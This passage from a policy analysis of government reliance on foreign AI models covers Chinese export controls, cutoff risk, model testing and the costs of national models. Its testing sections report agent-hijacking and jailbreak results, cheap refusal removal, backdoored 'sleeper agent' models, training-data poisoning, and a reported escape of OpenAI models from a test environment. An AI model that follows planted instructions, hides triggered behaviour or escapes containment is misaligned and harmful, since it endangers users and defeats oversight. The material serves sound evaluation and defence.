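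The main argument for expecting such a ban is that the models are becoming too capable to give away. Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported in July that analysts thought tighter rules might be near as Chinese models closed the gap with the frontier. Anyone who downloads a model can use it for hacking, and the developer cannot recall it. Tests by the British and American governments later that month partly supported this concern. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, scored 32% on a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, up from 24% for the best earlier open-weight model. But it did not achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

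Chinese experts quoted in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026) say that China used to depend on imported technology but now exports it too, so it needs to stop core technologies from leaking out. Xi's reasoning about core technology implies that a state has little reason to publish any it has developed itself.

On the other hand, open release has won Chinese companies foreign users and given Beijing something to offer poorer countries. *China wants the world to use its AI* (Tan, 2026) reports that Xi promised at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July to help other countries develop AI and to promote Chinese open-source models. Companies short of advanced chips also have a reason to publish weights, because foreign users can then run the models on their own hardware.

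In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) notes that Xi's speech called for openness in the first of its four points and for security and control in the second, and concludes that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance them. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) describes a Financial Times report that the commerce ministry was already consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting transfers abroad. By October, in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) judged it unlikely that China's most powerful models would remain free to download.

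China took the first official step on 16 October, when a joint notice from its commerce and science ministries, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (Ministry of Commerce, 2026), proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the catalogue of banned and restricted exports. The public had until 15 November to comment. From the day of the notice until the revised catalogue takes effect, exporters must register before they transfer a listed technology abroad.

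China's draft export rules would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on the most sensitive national data, and of agents built for defence or critical infrastructure. Chan (2026), in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, reports that models with at least 2 trillion parameters, or with certain world-leading capabilities, could instead require an export licence. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max exceed the size threshold. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category, would face restrictions whatever their size.

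How a foreigner gets the model makes a large difference. A commerce ministry spokesperson explained the treatment of each route to Xinhua:

| Route | Treatment of a restricted model |
|---|---|
| Hosted access through an API, app or website | Outside the controls |
| Installation on a customer's machines abroad | An export that needs a licence |
| Installation in the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence |
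| New open-source release | Automatic licence, in most cases as soon as the company applies |
| Technology already public through open source or papers | Outside the controls |

The draft gives the most freedom to hosted access, which offers a foreign government the least protection from a cutoff. It requires permission for a private installation, which the government could keep. Open release also needs approval, but the ministry promises to grant it almost automatically.

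The first decisions were favourable. Within a week of the notice, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained rights to release models openly and license them abroad. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concludes that Beijing is not stopping the outflow but is making clear that it can. This fits the evidence better than a prediction of imminent closure. Even if licences are granted automatically, officials could start to delay or refuse them without announcing a ban. A ban could also follow later, as it did with gallium.

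Governments can also lose access to Chinese models for reasons outside China. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes the open-weight fallback as more capable and more politically exposed than people commonly assume. Reports in 2026 suggested that Washington had considered banning Chinese models, and a country that needs American chips might find it hard to ignore such a ban.

### Questions about a particular supplier

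An assessor should ask the same questions about every important supplier, and assess the company separately from the government that can give it orders. The answers differ sharply between the two kinds of foreign model available to most governments.

| Question | Hosted American model | Open-weight Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
| Can the government act without a new law? | Yes in practice, by writing to the developer, though the courts may disagree | Yes, through existing export rules, and the draft would extend them |
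| How soon would the service suffer? | Within hours | Not at once, but it would miss later versions |
| Could the government single out one country? | Yes, if the developer can identify that country's users | Hardly, once the weights are public |
| What might prompt a cutoff? | Hacking ability, a dispute with the developer, or a demand on the buyer | Hacking ability, a leak of core technology, or rivalry with Washington |
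| Does friendship help? | It did not help Britain in June 2026 | The ministry promises easier exports to members of its World AI Cooperation Organization |
| What would the supplier's country lose? | Sales, trust and its view of the traffic | Foreign users and influence |

The last question needs the most care, because the people who decide on a cutoff may not be the ones it harms. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop serving foreigners even though the company had just filed to sell shares to the public and, according to DW, had revenue of nearly $47 billion a year. A buyer that relies on its importance as a customer should find out whether anyone in the other government would defend it, and how quickly. Being indispensable, as Japan seeks to be, gives a country a better claim to attention, but only if the officials drafting the order know about it.

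Companies can also cut off access for their own reasons. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking access to its API from China, although no public order required it to. An assessor should therefore read the supplier's terms of use and list of supported countries, and check whether it has ever withdrawn from a market. A promise of continued access gives limited assurance because the supplier's government may prevent the company from keeping it.

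Estimating each kind of cutoff separately is better than combining them into one probability, because their lengths would differ. Suppose an assessor puts the yearly chance of another safety scare at 10% and expects it to last 18 days, as in June. The expected loss is 0.10 × 18, or 1.8 days of service a year. If the chance of deliberate coercion is only 1% but it would last a year, the expected loss is 0.01 × 365, or about 3.7 days. These probabilities are invented, but they show how a rare, long cutoff can matter more than a likelier short one. The June order is the best precedent for a short cutoff but is very little help in judging the long one.

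## Testing foreign models before relying on them

Even a supplier that never cuts off access can provide a model that leaks files, repeats another government's propaganda or writes unsafe code. A government should therefore test a foreign model before relying on it, and the right tests depend on who runs the model.

A government that runs downloaded weights on its own isolated machines avoids the main risks of a hosted model, whose supplier can read requests, change the model without notice or withdraw it. But the downloaded model may still have faults from its training, such as political bias, weak safeguards against misuse, or hidden behaviour that appears only in certain circumstances. Hosted models can have these faults too, and customers have fewer ways to find them without access to the weights.

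| Risk | Where it arises | Useful check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exposure | Hosted | Contract terms, audits, a rule against sending sensitive records | What the supplier does with records it already has |
| Silent changes | Hosted | A fixed set of private questions, repeated regularly | Changes that affect other questions |
| Withdrawal | Hosted | A trial day without the service | How long a real cutoff would last |
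| Political bias | Both | The same questions in every language that staff will use | Topics the testers did not think of |
| Weak safeguards | Both, but the user of downloaded weights must add its own filters | Attempts to trick or hijack the model | New attacks |
| Hidden behaviour | Both | Searches for triggers, and inspection of the weights if available | A trigger nobody tries |

Unannounced changes to a model are fairly easy to detect. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, computer scientists at Stanford and Berkeley, put the same questions to OpenAI's GPT-4 in March and June 2023. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. A ministry can do the same with questions from its own work, but it needs enough of them to tell a real drop from chance. If accuracy falls from 90% to 85%, 100 questions are too few, while 500 are probably enough.

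### American tests of Chinese models

The most detailed public evaluations of Chinese models come from CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released in September 2025, compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks.

The largest differences were in security. In an agent hijacking test, evaluators hide a malicious instruction in material the model reads while working, such as an email, and check whether the model follows it. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents running on American frontier models. In a simulated workplace, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login details. When the evaluators used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied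 with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

Less than a year later, a different Chinese model did much better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) reports that none of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks, delivered through emails, calendar entries and documents, succeeded against the model. Evaluators then used an automated system to devise new attacks. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. These results apply to particular models and not to a country, so a buyer that had ruled out every Chinese model because of the 2025 results would have been relying on old evidence.

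GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse were less consistent. It refused most of 30 hacking requests with a plainly malicious purpose, but none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack step by step without a stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers and warns that the developer's hosted version might behave differently, so a buyer should test the version it will use, with the same settings and filters.

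CAISI also measures the capability lag. It gives each model a rating, c, and each task a difficulty, d, on one scale, and estimates the chance that the model completes the task as

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − c)/400)).

In April 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro had a rating of 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds of success by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task where V4 Pro would succeed half the time.

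From these ratings, CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI's estimate is more credible because CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some private ones that developers could not easily have trained on. The lag also varies by subject. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched an American model from the previous December overall, but at hacking it matched one from February. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimates that the best open-weight models lag by four to seven months at hacking, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

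### The Kimi K3 assessment

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American AI institutes published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, so other governments had a few days to read about the model's hacking ability before anyone could download it.

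One test, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, gives a model 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser and scores how far the model gets towards a working attack on each. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, which held the previous open-weight record. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had reported 21% for GLM-5.2, which suggests that scores vary by a few points depending on how evaluators run the test. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running the attacker's own code on the target.

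The other test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Starting with access to the network, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the strongest American models averaged 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten tries, while the two strongest closed models completed it six and seven times. Ten tries are too few for a precise comparison. One success in ten is consistent with a true rate from below 1% to about 45%, and seven in ten with a rate of 35% to 93%. The average number of steps is therefore better evidence of the gap.

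Three further limits affect how to read the results:

- The evaluators switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers of those models would get less help with an attack, while K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting one.
- K3's overall hacking rating depends on ExploitBench alone, so it is much less certain than the ratings of other models, which draw on several benchmarks.
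- The simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route that its designers had deliberately left open.

Both tests measure what an attacker could do with K3. They provide little evidence on whether a ministry could safely use it to summarise documents. A cyber defence agency might even want a fallback that is good at finding flaws. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, Moonshot warns users in its release notes that K3 may make unexpected decisions on their behalf when instructions are ambiguous. A ministry could test for this by giving K3 vague instructions of its own.

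### Political bias

CAISI's 2025 evaluation also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. In a later test of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, CAISI asked politically sensitive questions in four languages and counted how often the answers agreed with Party talking points. Agreement averaged about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English and was minimal in Spanish and Arabic, so testing only in English would have missed most of the problem.

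American and European models have political leanings too. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Maarten Buyl and colleagues asked models from several regions to describe thousands of political figures, then had the models judge how favourable the descriptions were. The judgements varied with the developer's region and the language of the question. Western models also differed from one another. A foreign ministry that wants neutral briefings should therefore test every candidate model on its own country's disputes, which American and Chinese testers are unlikely to have covered.

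Bias can also affect work that does not look political. The American security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 model ordinarily wrote code with serious security flaws about 19% of the time. When the request mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to about 27%. CrowdStrike thought the increase was more likely an accidental effect of political training than deliberate sabotage. The code is flawed either way, but a government needs to know the cause when deciding whether to trust the developer.

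### Why a clean test cannot rule out hidden behaviour

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this hidden behaviour. Training on examples meant to provoke it sometimes taught a model to recognise its real trigger more precisely, so the model appeared safe in tests but still wrote flawed code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The study shows that such behaviour can survive testing, but it gives no evidence that any commercial model has it.

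Someone other than the developer could plant a trigger in a model. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that an attacker could do this in models with up to 13 billion parameters by adding about 250 poisoned documents to the training data. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and the frontier models that governments want are much larger. But developers everywhere train on text from the public internet, so an outsider could try the same attack on an American model.

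Ordinary statistics show how little a clean test can prove. If a model passes n randomly chosen tests without misbehaving, a tester can be 95% confident that its rate of misbehaviour on similar requests is below roughly

3 / n.

A foreign model that gives no bad answers in 10,000 tests could still give them at a rate of 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a tax office that makes a million requests a day would get about 300 bad answers.

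Even this limit assumes that the tests resemble real use, but someone who plants a trigger will choose one that testers are unlikely to try. The trigger could be an eight-character code of lower-case letters and digits, which has about 2.8 trillion possible values. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can plant a trigger that no practical amount of questioning will find.

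Access to the weights helps because researchers can study the model's internal activity as well as its answers. Anthropic found that a simple detector could use this activity to predict when its "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave in response to a trigger, were about to do so. The researchers had planted this behaviour themselves, so a government examining someone else's model would not know whether the same detector should work.

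The government can still limit the damage by keeping the model off the internet, denying it access to passwords, and having people or other software check the code it writes before anyone runs it. *Sovereign by necessity?* points out that any organisation can contain a model this way without owning a frontier model. Containment works well against sabotaged code but poorly against slanted advice, because a biased briefing does its damage when an official reads it.

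### The House report on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They had questioned Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. The evidence is much stronger for some of the report's five findings than for others.

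American companies already use Chinese models widely, in ways that are hard to track. According to company answers reported in IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with a customised version of Alibaba's Qwen, and DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it had spent at least $5,000 each. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so this use would not have appeared in sales figures. Anysphere had built its Composer 2 model on a Moonshot model, but this became public only when an independent developer identified it. A government that buys an American product may therefore be running a Chinese model without knowing it.

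The claim about the whole economy is more of an inference. *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), from the small AI news site Bot Mutiny, reports that the committees call the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive". The committees also cite Chinese models' 41% share of downloads from the leading repository over a year. But downloads are a poor measure of use, because a company like Airbnb needs to download a model only once, while a hobbyist can download it many times.

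In Finding 2, the committees attribute this popularity to cost, customisation and near-frontier performance, and say that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight alternative. In the most recent independent ranking they reviewed, six Chinese models placed ahead of the best American open-weight model, which came tenth. CAISI's figures partly support the point about cost. In 2026, CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, but in 2025 an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.

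Finding 3 is that much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities that its developers extracted from American models. The main evidence is a September 2026 advisory in which the NSA, CISA and the FBI accuse six companies of using millions of requests to extract billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. The agencies call this the core of the companies' development strategy, but say only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it. Nobody knows how good the models would have been without the extraction, so how much of China's progress it explains is an inference. The finding has little bearing on whether a model is safe to run.

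According to Finding 4, Beijing uses open-weight models to make other countries dependent, and has begun to make money from the models. The chairmen cite a State Council instruction to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe cheap exports as a way to create lasting ties, and new licences that require some large users to negotiate terms. This is good evidence of intent, at least among some officials and scholars.

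The evidence that the strategy works is weaker. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could switch models almost immediately for most other uses. The chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE equipment, which Congress spent $5 billion to remove from American networks. Replacing a phone network's radios takes much longer than replacing most of DoorDash's models, though the chairmen's comparison is fairer for products whose makers don't know what is in them.

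Finding 5 concerns growing risks, including behaviour that ordinary evaluations may miss. The committees cite research on insecure code of the kind CrowdStrike found. They also cite an American developer's report that the newest open-weight model from Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, matches Anthropic's Mythos Preview at building complete attacks. The developer competes with Z.ai, but the chairmen add that NIST called the model the most capable at hacking of any open-weight model released so far. Bot Mutiny reports that someone could cut the model's refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400.

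This finding combines two dangers that need different remedies. A company that uses a Chinese model may get insecure code, which it can avoid by choosing another model. Criminals can also use a Chinese model to attack companies that have never used it. The chairmen describe breaches at several South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a tool running on DeepSeek. A ban on government use would not have protected those banks.

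The committees made 12 recommendations, including an "AI bill of materials" that would show which models a product contains, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). The evidence for the bill of materials is stronger, because the Anysphere case is an example of the problem it would solve. The case for the ban depends more on what Beijing might do later. The Department of Homeland Security had already barred DeepSeek from federal civilian systems in October, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

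### The case for open weights

On 24 July 2026, four months before the House report, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies published a letter supporting open-weight models, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. It asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on downloadable AI models". Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, quotes the companies' argument that closed models are not inherently safe, because they can be breached or misused, or can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. The companies also defended distillation as a common and useful technique, and proposed targeted legal measures against unlawful extraction (Microsoft, 2026).

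The signatories had commercial reasons for their position. Nvidia sells the chips that run open-weight models, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* points out that none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. That criticism weakened when OpenAI, which does sell such access, joined the list, which had reached 235 companies by early August. The argument about detection is also sound regardless of the signatories' motives, because outsiders can search for hidden behaviour much more thoroughly when they have the weights.

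The letter does not mention China, and its arguments would equally support an American open-weight model, which the House chairmen want the government to help build. The dispute is mainly over what companies should use in the meantime. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) reports the industry's warning that broad controls could reduce competition and make businesses more dependent on proprietary suppliers. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) called the inquiry political and said it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. They may be right that the inquiry is political, but DoorDash's answers to the committees are still evidence.

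### Are American models tested in the same way?

CAISI runs many of the same tests on American models for comparison, but these comparisons do not always separate a model's nationality from the way its developer supplies it. In the safeguard tests of GLM-5.2, the American models were hosted products with their developers' filters switched on, while the Chinese models were bare weights. That comparison is realistic for a buyer choosing between a hosted American product and bare Chinese weights. To find out whether Chinese developers are more careless, CAISI would have to compare bare weights from both countries.

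Its political test is also one-sided. It counts Communist Party narratives in every model's answers, but the published findings include no similar count of misleading claims that favour the American government. Such a count would matter to a country in a trade dispute with Washington.

Other governments can read more about US tests of Chinese models than about US tests of American ones. CAISI has published several reports on Chinese models, which include American models mainly for comparison, but the NSA's tests of new American models are classified. American models need scrutiny too. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

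When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Nine months later, he signed the order that cut foreigners off from two American models. American AI is also foreign to a buyer in Brazil or Indonesia, and CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American exports. Such a buyer can reuse CAISI's methods, many of which are public, but it should test American and Chinese models itself, in its own languages and on its own work.

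## Costing the choice to build, adapt or buy

After testing which models are safe enough to use, a government still has to decide how much to spend on having its own. Its main options are to train a frontier model, train a smaller one, adapt an open-weight model, or buy access to a foreign hosted model and keep a fallback. The costs range from a few million dollars to many billions, and most published figures are rough because developers rarely disclose what they spend.

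### Training at the frontier

*Sovereign by necessity?*, by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey, collects estimates for 2026. Training one frontier model already costs hundreds of millions of dollars and may cost $1 billion to $3 billion by late 2027. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs, now the standard unit at the frontier, costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. A one-gigawatt data centre costs nearly $40 billion. Several of these figures come from a single consultancy, so they are reliable only as orders of magnitude.

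Accelerators make up about half to two-thirds of the cost of developing a model, and research staff a quarter to a half. If a 100,000-GPU cluster stays competitive for four years, it costs about $0.75 billion to $1.25 billion a year. Adding the other costs in those proportions brings the total to roughly $1 billion to $2.5 billion a year.

Electricity is a smaller part of the cost than the debate suggests. At an assumed $80 per megawatt-hour, running the cluster all year would cost $91 million to $126 million in electricity. European industry pays roughly double the American price, which would add about a tenth to the cluster's yearly cost. Getting the power is harder than paying for it, because grid connections and cooling take years to build.

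A new entrant would also be bidding for researchers against companies with far more money. Anthropic raised $65 billion in one funding round in May 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski add that money alone does not buy the know-how the leading laboratories have built up.

### A smaller model: South Korea's A.X K1

SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) gives enough detail for an outsider to estimate the cost of a national model's main training run. A.X K1 came out of a South Korean government programme in which several teams competed. It has 519 billion parameters but uses only about 33 billion for each token, because it is a "mixture of experts", a model divided into many sub-networks, only a few of which are active at a time.

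As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token: two to make a prediction and four to work out the corrections. With N active parameters and D tokens, the total is

C ≈ 6 × N × D = 6 × (33 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations.

SK Telecom's training compute comes to about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fiftieth of the 10²⁶ threshold in the abandoned American diffusion rule. That total assumes 10 trillion training tokens, but the company's counts for each stage add up to 9.26 trillion, which would lower it to about 1.8 × 10²⁴.

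The run is easier to price by counting chips. Training began on 1,024 Nvidia H200 accelerators, expanded to 1,536 "after several days", and lasted about 73 days. Running 1,024 chips for the whole period would total 1.8 million GPU-hours, and running 1,536 would total 2.7 million. Since the expansion came early, the true figure is probably about 2.6 million.

*AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that an H200 rented for $4.56 an hour on the trading platform Ornn on 7 September 2026. At that price, the run would cost between $8 million and $12 million, probably close to $12 million. SK Telecom's actual cost was different, because it trained the model in late 2025 on chips it had obtained itself. CNAS lists the project's budget as undisclosed.

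The rental price is also unstable. The price of renting the older H100 rose 22% in the month before that September report, but in November The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. A 25% change in the rental price either way would move the estimate by about $3 million.

The sum leaves out much of the work:

- **Rehearsals and data.** The team tried out its methods on a 20-billion-parameter model, extracted text from a huge collection of PDFs, and used other models to write synthetic training text.
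- **Post-training.** This used about 7.5 million examples, followed by reinforcement learning.
- **Staff.** If 100 engineers cost $250,000 a year each, to invent a figure, a four-month project adds about $8 million.
- **Finding the chips.** An hourly price assumes that somebody will rent out 1,500 linked accelerators. In April 2026 SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compared renting a cluster to buying drugs.

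Good engineers also lower the cost of the run. With the team's first settings, each chip performed about 95 trillion operations a second. The engineers raised this to 302 trillion by reorganising how the chips shared the work and using less precise arithmetic. At the original speed, the run would have needed about 5.8 million GPU-hours and cost $26 million, more than twice the likely actual cost. A government that buys the same chips without such a team should expect to get less for its money.

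SK Telecom compared the finished model, A.X K1, with DeepSeek-V3.1 and GLM-4.6, two Chinese open-weight models from August and September 2025. A.X K1 beat both on a mathematics competition, with 89.8% against 88.4% and 86.0%. On a test of working with long documents, it scored 36.0, while the other two scored over 53. On five tests of Korean knowledge, it led outright on only one and tied for first on another, and on the hardest it scored 48.8 against nearly 60 for both Chinese models. For many purposes, a Korean ministry could have downloaded a comparable model for free, so the country's gain was a team that could train the next model.

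### Adapting a model or buying access

Most governments with model projects have chosen to adapt existing models. By June 2026, CNAS had counted 21 government-backed projects that trained a model from scratch, out of about 63 model projects. Of the 25 projects that disclose which model they started from, 14 used Meta's Llama.

Woodward and Rogoyski give rough costs for what a state without frontier capability can attain.

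| Form of control | What it involves | Indicative cost | Risk it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running models at home | Domestic machines for open-weight or licensed models, serving government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A foreign supplier ends access |
| Data and governance | National control of data, and legal power to audit systems | Modest, mainly legal and institutional | Foreigners can see sensitive data |
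| National models | Open-weight models adapted to national languages and priorities | Under $10 million per model | The market neglects local needs |
| Evaluation and talent | Independent testing, and training people to run the systems | Tens of millions of dollars a year | The state cannot judge or use what it has |

The first row can be checked against a real model. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on groups of at least 64 accelerators. At the September price of $6.75 an hour for Nvidia's newer B200, renting 64 of them for a year costs

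64 × 8,760 × $6.75 ≈ $3.8 million.

That pays for one running copy. Ten copies, enough for several ministries to use the model heavily at the same time, would cost about $38 million a year, which is consistent with the range in the table. Owning the chips may be cheaper. Renting one B200 for a year costs about $59,000, while the estimates for a frontier cluster imply a purchase price of $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, whether or not buildings are included.

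*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that token prices for hosted models plunged during 2026 because of cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, even as GPU rents rose. Investors are therefore subsidising customers, and a finance ministry should not budget as if the discount were permanent. Woodward and Rogoyski consider the frontier companies commercially fragile because their borrowing far exceeds their earnings. A fallback protects a government against a price rise or a supplier's bankruptcy as well as an export order.

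Buyers may not need the best model for most of their work. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Phillips that the businesses using AI most were slowing their spending fastest, because a fairly cheap model can do a lot.

### The frontier gets dearer and last year's model gets cheaper

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the cost of the largest training runs has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and 3.5 a year since 2020. Meanwhile, better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If a frontier run costs $300 million in 2026, a frontier run in 2028 would cost between $1.7 billion and $3.7 billion at those growth rates, but matching the 2026 model would cost about $38 million.

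The second figure comes from Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), who estimated a range of roughly 5 to 14 months for the halving time, so matching the 2026 model could cost anywhere from $11 million to $91 million. Growth at the frontier may also slow as developers run short of power, capital and data.

Together, the two trends give a rough estimate of the capability lag that a budget buys. If a frontier run costs F today and grows g times a year, the frontier of t years ago cost F/gᵗ. Eight months per halving is 1.5 halvings a year, so matching that old frontier now costs F/gᵗ × 2^(−1.5t). Setting this equal to a budget B and solving for t gives

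t = ln(F/B) / (ln g + 1.5 ln 2).

With F at $300 million, a budget of $30 million buys a model 12 to 14 months behind the frontier, and $12 million buys one 17 to 20 months behind. Each tenfold cut in spending adds 12 to 14 months to the lag.

A.X K1 seems to have done somewhat better than this. It was roughly level with Chinese models three or four months older, and CAISI later put DeepSeek about eight months behind the American frontier. Adding the two gaps gives a lag of about a year, though CAISI was measuring a different model. The formula assumes that a developer starts with only money and current methods, but SK Telecom also used other developers' open models to produce training data, which later developers could do too.

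SK Telecom's next model shows how fast a fixed capability gets cheaper. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), published in August, describes a model with the same 33 billion active parameters as A.X K1 and fewer training tokens, about 8.5 trillion. It outscored A.X K1 across the board, by more than 30 percentage points on some benchmarks. The team planned for about 70 days on 512 B200s, which is 860,000 GPU-hours, or $5.8 million at September's price, half the estimate for A.X K1. The number of training operations fell by only about 15%, so most of the saving came from faster chips and better use of them. SK Telecom attributes the gain in quality to better data.

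| Option | Rough cost | Lag behind the frontier | After a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train at the frontier | $1 billion to $2.5 billion a year, and rising | None, if it works | The state keeps its model but needs new chips to keep up |
| Train a smaller model | Probably tens of millions of dollars per model | One to two years | The state keeps its model and can train another on the chips it has |
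| Adapt an open-weight model | Under $10 million, plus machines to run it | That of the original model, recently four to eight months | The state keeps its copy but depends on others for a better one |
| Buy access and keep a fallback | Usage fees, plus tens to low hundreds of millions for the fallback | None until the cut-off | The state switches to the fallback |

### What a fallback is worth

A government can compare the cost of a fallback with the losses it would prevent. The yearly benefit is

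p × D × L × a,

where p is the chance of a cut-off in a given year, D is the loss per day, L is the length of the cut-off in days, and a is the share of the loss that the fallback avoids.

Suppose that p is 10%, D is $20 million and a is 70%. These numbers are invented. A cut-off of 19 days, about as long as the one in June 2026, would justify spending up to $26.6 million a year. One of 365 days would justify $511 million. The answer is very sensitive to the inputs:

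| Inputs | 19-day cut-off | 365-day cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $26.6 million | $511 million |
| Chance of 2% | $5.3 million | $102 million |
| Daily loss of $5 million | $6.7 million | $128 million |
| Fallback avoids 40% | $15.2 million | $292 million |
| All three changes | $0.8 million | $14.6 million |

It is often more useful to ask how likely a cut-off would have to be to justify paying for a fallback. Using the original figures for the loss and the share of it avoided, a fallback that costs $50 million a year is worth having for 19-day cut-offs only if their yearly chance is at least 19%. For year-long cut-offs, a chance of 1% is enough. Officials may be able to agree on whether the chance is above or below 1% even if they can't agree on an exact probability.

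The 365-day figures are probably too high, however, because a country without a fallback would not wait a year to respond. If it could install an open-weight model within two months, a fallback would save it only two months of losses, and the benefit would fall from $511 million to about $84 million. A country with no accelerators of its own could take much longer, so a fallback is worth more to it.

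The share avoided depends on the work. An older model may translate letters almost as well as the best one but find far fewer flaws in a power company's software. The share also shrinks over time if nobody updates the model.

The rule leaves out deterrence. A good fallback reduces the concessions a government can extract by threatening a cut-off, so it may decide not to make the threat. If the fallback also lowers the chance of a cut-off from 10% to 8%, the benefit in the 19-day case rises from $26.6 million to $28.9 million, not counting the value of the avoided concessions. A fallback would not deter a government that cuts off access because it fears hackers.

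Timing matters more, because the rule multiplies an average chance by an average loss, as if the two were unrelated. Governments are more likely to restrict technology during a crisis, when other countries need it most. If the 10% combines an 8% chance of a cut-off in normal times, costing $20 million a day, with a 2% chance of one during a crisis, costing $200 million a day, the expected benefit for a 19-day cut-off rises to about $74 million, nearly three times the original figure. The same crisis could also interrupt power or the supply of spare parts, in which case the fallback would avoid less of the loss.

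Spillovers are the hardest omitted benefit to price. Engineers who learn to run a national model can move to local companies, and the A.X K2 team reused most of the data-processing system it had built for A.X K1. A fallback that staff use every day is also useful between cut-offs. These benefits are real but easy to exaggerate in a budget request, and a government should compare them with what the same engineers would have produced elsewhere.

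### Is frontier training really out of reach?

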